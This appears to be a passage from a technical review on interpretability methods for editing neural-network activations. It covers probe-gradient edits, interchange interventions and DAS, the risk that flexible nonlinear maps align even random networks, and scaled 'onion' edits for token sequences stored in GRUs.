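Gradient descent through a probe edits an activation to change the probe's output, but the edit may not change anything the model uses. Researchers train probes on natural activations, so a probe's output on other activations depends on how it extrapolates. Two probes can therefore agree on every natural activation and still produce very different edits.

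Suppose one probe outputs the angle θ on the weekday circle, in radians, and another outputs θ + (r − 1), where r is the distance from the centre. Both give the correct angle on the circle, where r is 1. We start at Monday (θ = 0) and follow the first probe's gradient in very small steps until its output is 2.69, the angle for Thursday. This takes us to Thursday. If we follow the second probe's gradient to the same output, we end at an angle of 38°, closest to Tuesday, and three times as far from the centre as any day. Most of the increase in the second probe's output came from r, which the model might ignore.

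Tucker and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. For example, the model was given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked "Who was desperate?" The probes were accurate, and they decoded the intended grammatical tree from the edited activations. But the model's answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which tree the edit encoded. The most likely explanation is that this model doesn't use the structure the probes detect, though Tucker and colleagues note that their results can't prove it.

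The change in the model's output is therefore the most important check, and predicting a specific change makes it much stronger. Any large disturbance might alter Othello-GPT's moves, but it is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for the new board. Tucker and colleagues had a similar safeguard because they used two trees for each sentence. An edit that only damaged the activation should affect the verb in much the same way whichever tree they chose.

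A second probe, trained separately on the same layer, can show whether the edit depends on the first probe's quirks. In the circle example, the exact angle probe would show that the second edit had stopped near Tuesday. Probes at later layers can show whether the change persists, as they did in Othello-GPT. Agreement between probes is still weaker evidence than the model's behaviour, because probes trained in similar ways can make the same errors.

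Researchers can also measure how far the edit has moved the activation from natural ones. They could use the Mahalanobis distance, which Vogels and colleagues used to limit steering strength, or the penalty that Grant and colleagues added to the loss to keep edited activations close to natural ones. A large distance is a warning sign, but neither measure can guarantee that the edit changed the right variable.

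John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test how well a probe can learn labels that have no meaning. The researcher assigns arbitrary labels to words and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe succeeds, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what the model represents. To check an edit, the researcher could also move the activation the same distance along the control probe's gradient and compare how the two edits affect the output.

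### Encode, swap and decode

A nonlinear map can also extend interchange interventions. Let φ be an invertible map from an activation to new coordinates. The researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, and applies φ⁻¹ to get the edited activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the special case in which φ is a rotation. If days lie on a circle, φ could convert the plane's two coordinates into a radius and an angle. Copying the angle would then change the day but keep the base activation's radius, which no swap of a linear subspace can do.

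Researchers can also learn φ by training a reversible network. Each layer splits the vector into two halves, a and b, and calculates

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G can be any neural networks. To undo the layer, we subtract G(a′) from b′ to recover b, then subtract F(b) from a′ to recover a. Stacking more of these layers makes the map more flexible.

This flexibility causes a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible map, researchers can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the task. Every swap then has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts, even if the network works in a completely different way. The theorem makes five assumptions:

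- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are realistic, though the third can fail for some language models with large vocabularies.

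For example, we can build such a map for a network that answers the 49 weekday questions. Each question has its own activation, so φ can give each activation one coordinate that identifies the question and another that holds any variable we like, such as the starting day. After a swap, the coordinates pair one question with another question's day. No natural activation has this combination, so we can define φ⁻¹ to turn it into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Every swap then succeeds, but only because we built the answers into the map.

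### Perfect scores from random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps in practice, using the matching task with which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS. With a linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which suggested that the network stored the two comparisons only in its early layers. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached more than 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

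Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the ones about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues had given GPT-2 Small. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a flexible map aligned them with the algorithm too. IIA was 100% for models of every size with random weights.

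In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

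The random networks can't do the task, which breaks the theorem's last assumption, so these experiments go further than the proof. But training evidently doesn't always find a perfect map, even when one exists. For an algorithm that copies the first object in the matching task, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their reversible network, because the object's identity seems to be present in the activations.

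### Limiting what the map can learn

One response is to test the map on inputs it couldn't have memorised. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role in judging an alignment. When they trained and tested on different names, the map failed on the new names. Their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. For a task involving months and durations, a stricter test might keep some month-duration pairs out of training.

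Researchers can also restrict the map before they see the results. They usually choose linear maps, which exclude curved codes by assumption. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that resembles the variable the researcher was looking for. A more expressive map made such false pathways more likely. In one case, it let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more expressive maps for difficult tasks where simple ones fail.

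Recent nonlinear edits to language models have mostly relied on restricted maps. A spline through centroids allows movement along only one curve, and Curveball uses a fixed polynomial function to compare activations. Feucht and colleagues kept their probes linear and checked them against DAS. They trained probes for every period from 1 to 150, then chose which periods to edit for each task by how much the probes' directions overlapped with the subspaces DAS had found. This check is useful because DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, while a probe selects them only by how well they predict the sum.

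### Tokens stored by size

A restricted nonlinear map can succeed where linear swaps fail. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single state vector. The GRUs were trained to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them, so the state had to hold the whole sequence.

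The smallest networks seem to use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs, and to mark its position by the size of the vector along that direction. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have directions at right angles, and the first three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b a c" then gives the state (0.1, 1, 0.01). The largest entry identifies b as the first token. The network outputs b and receives it back as its next input, which lets it subtract b from the state and leaves a as the largest entry. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

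Now suppose we want to replace the second token with the second token of "c c a", whose state is (0.01, 0, 1.1). If we copy the entry for c, the base state becomes (0.1, 1, 1.1), and the first token to come out is c instead of b. The entry carries the first two positions of the source sequence together, so no linear subspace contains the second position alone. The right edit adds the difference between the two tokens at the second position's size:

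(0.1, 1, 0.01) + 0.1 × (−1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0.11)

This gives "b c c", as intended.

Csordás and colleagues learned this edit from data. To change the token at position j, they used

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

Here E holds one learned vector for each token, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and g, γ, β and b are learned vectors that set how the size changes with position. They compared it with two linear swaps using a form of DAS. In one they looked for a separate subspace for each token, and in the other for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network repeated the complete edited sequence correctly.

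| Size of state | Accuracy without edits | Swap of single tokens | Swap of token pairs | Scaled edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Two controls support the explanation for the small networks. When Csordás and colleagues set γ and β to 1, which prevented the edit from learning how magnitude changes with position, its accuracy with a state of size 64 fell from 87% to 21%. DAS also found linear subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, so the size of the state alone didn't cause its failure here.

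The nonlinear edit worked because its form suited the way the network encodes the sequence, not because it was more flexible. At size 64, the edit has 2,176 learned parameters, while a rotation in 64 dimensions already has 2,016 degrees of freedom before DAS assigns the rotated dimensions to positions. A general nonlinear probe would not have worked in its place, because a multi-layer probe that predicted all the tokens at once could not decode the sequence. Only probes that decoded and removed the tokens one at a time succeeded.

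The peeling method also gives an approximate encoder for the state. It identifies each token, subtracts that token's scaled vector, and keeps the remainder. Swapping one token and then adding the scaled vectors back to the remainder is equivalent to the scaled edit. The encoder isn't perfectly invertible because its probe identifies tokens with 98% accuracy.

Csordás and colleagues found that onion codes were the only solution in their smallest networks, but did not test whether transformers use them. An onion code also suits reading a list in order better than looking up an arbitrary item. In the largest networks, the scaled edit still worked 94% of the time, even though each position had its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest the edit worked because those networks also store the tokens by closing their gates in order, which the scaled edit can approximate. If they had tested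 only the scaled edit, they could have mistaken the large networks' linear code for an onion code.
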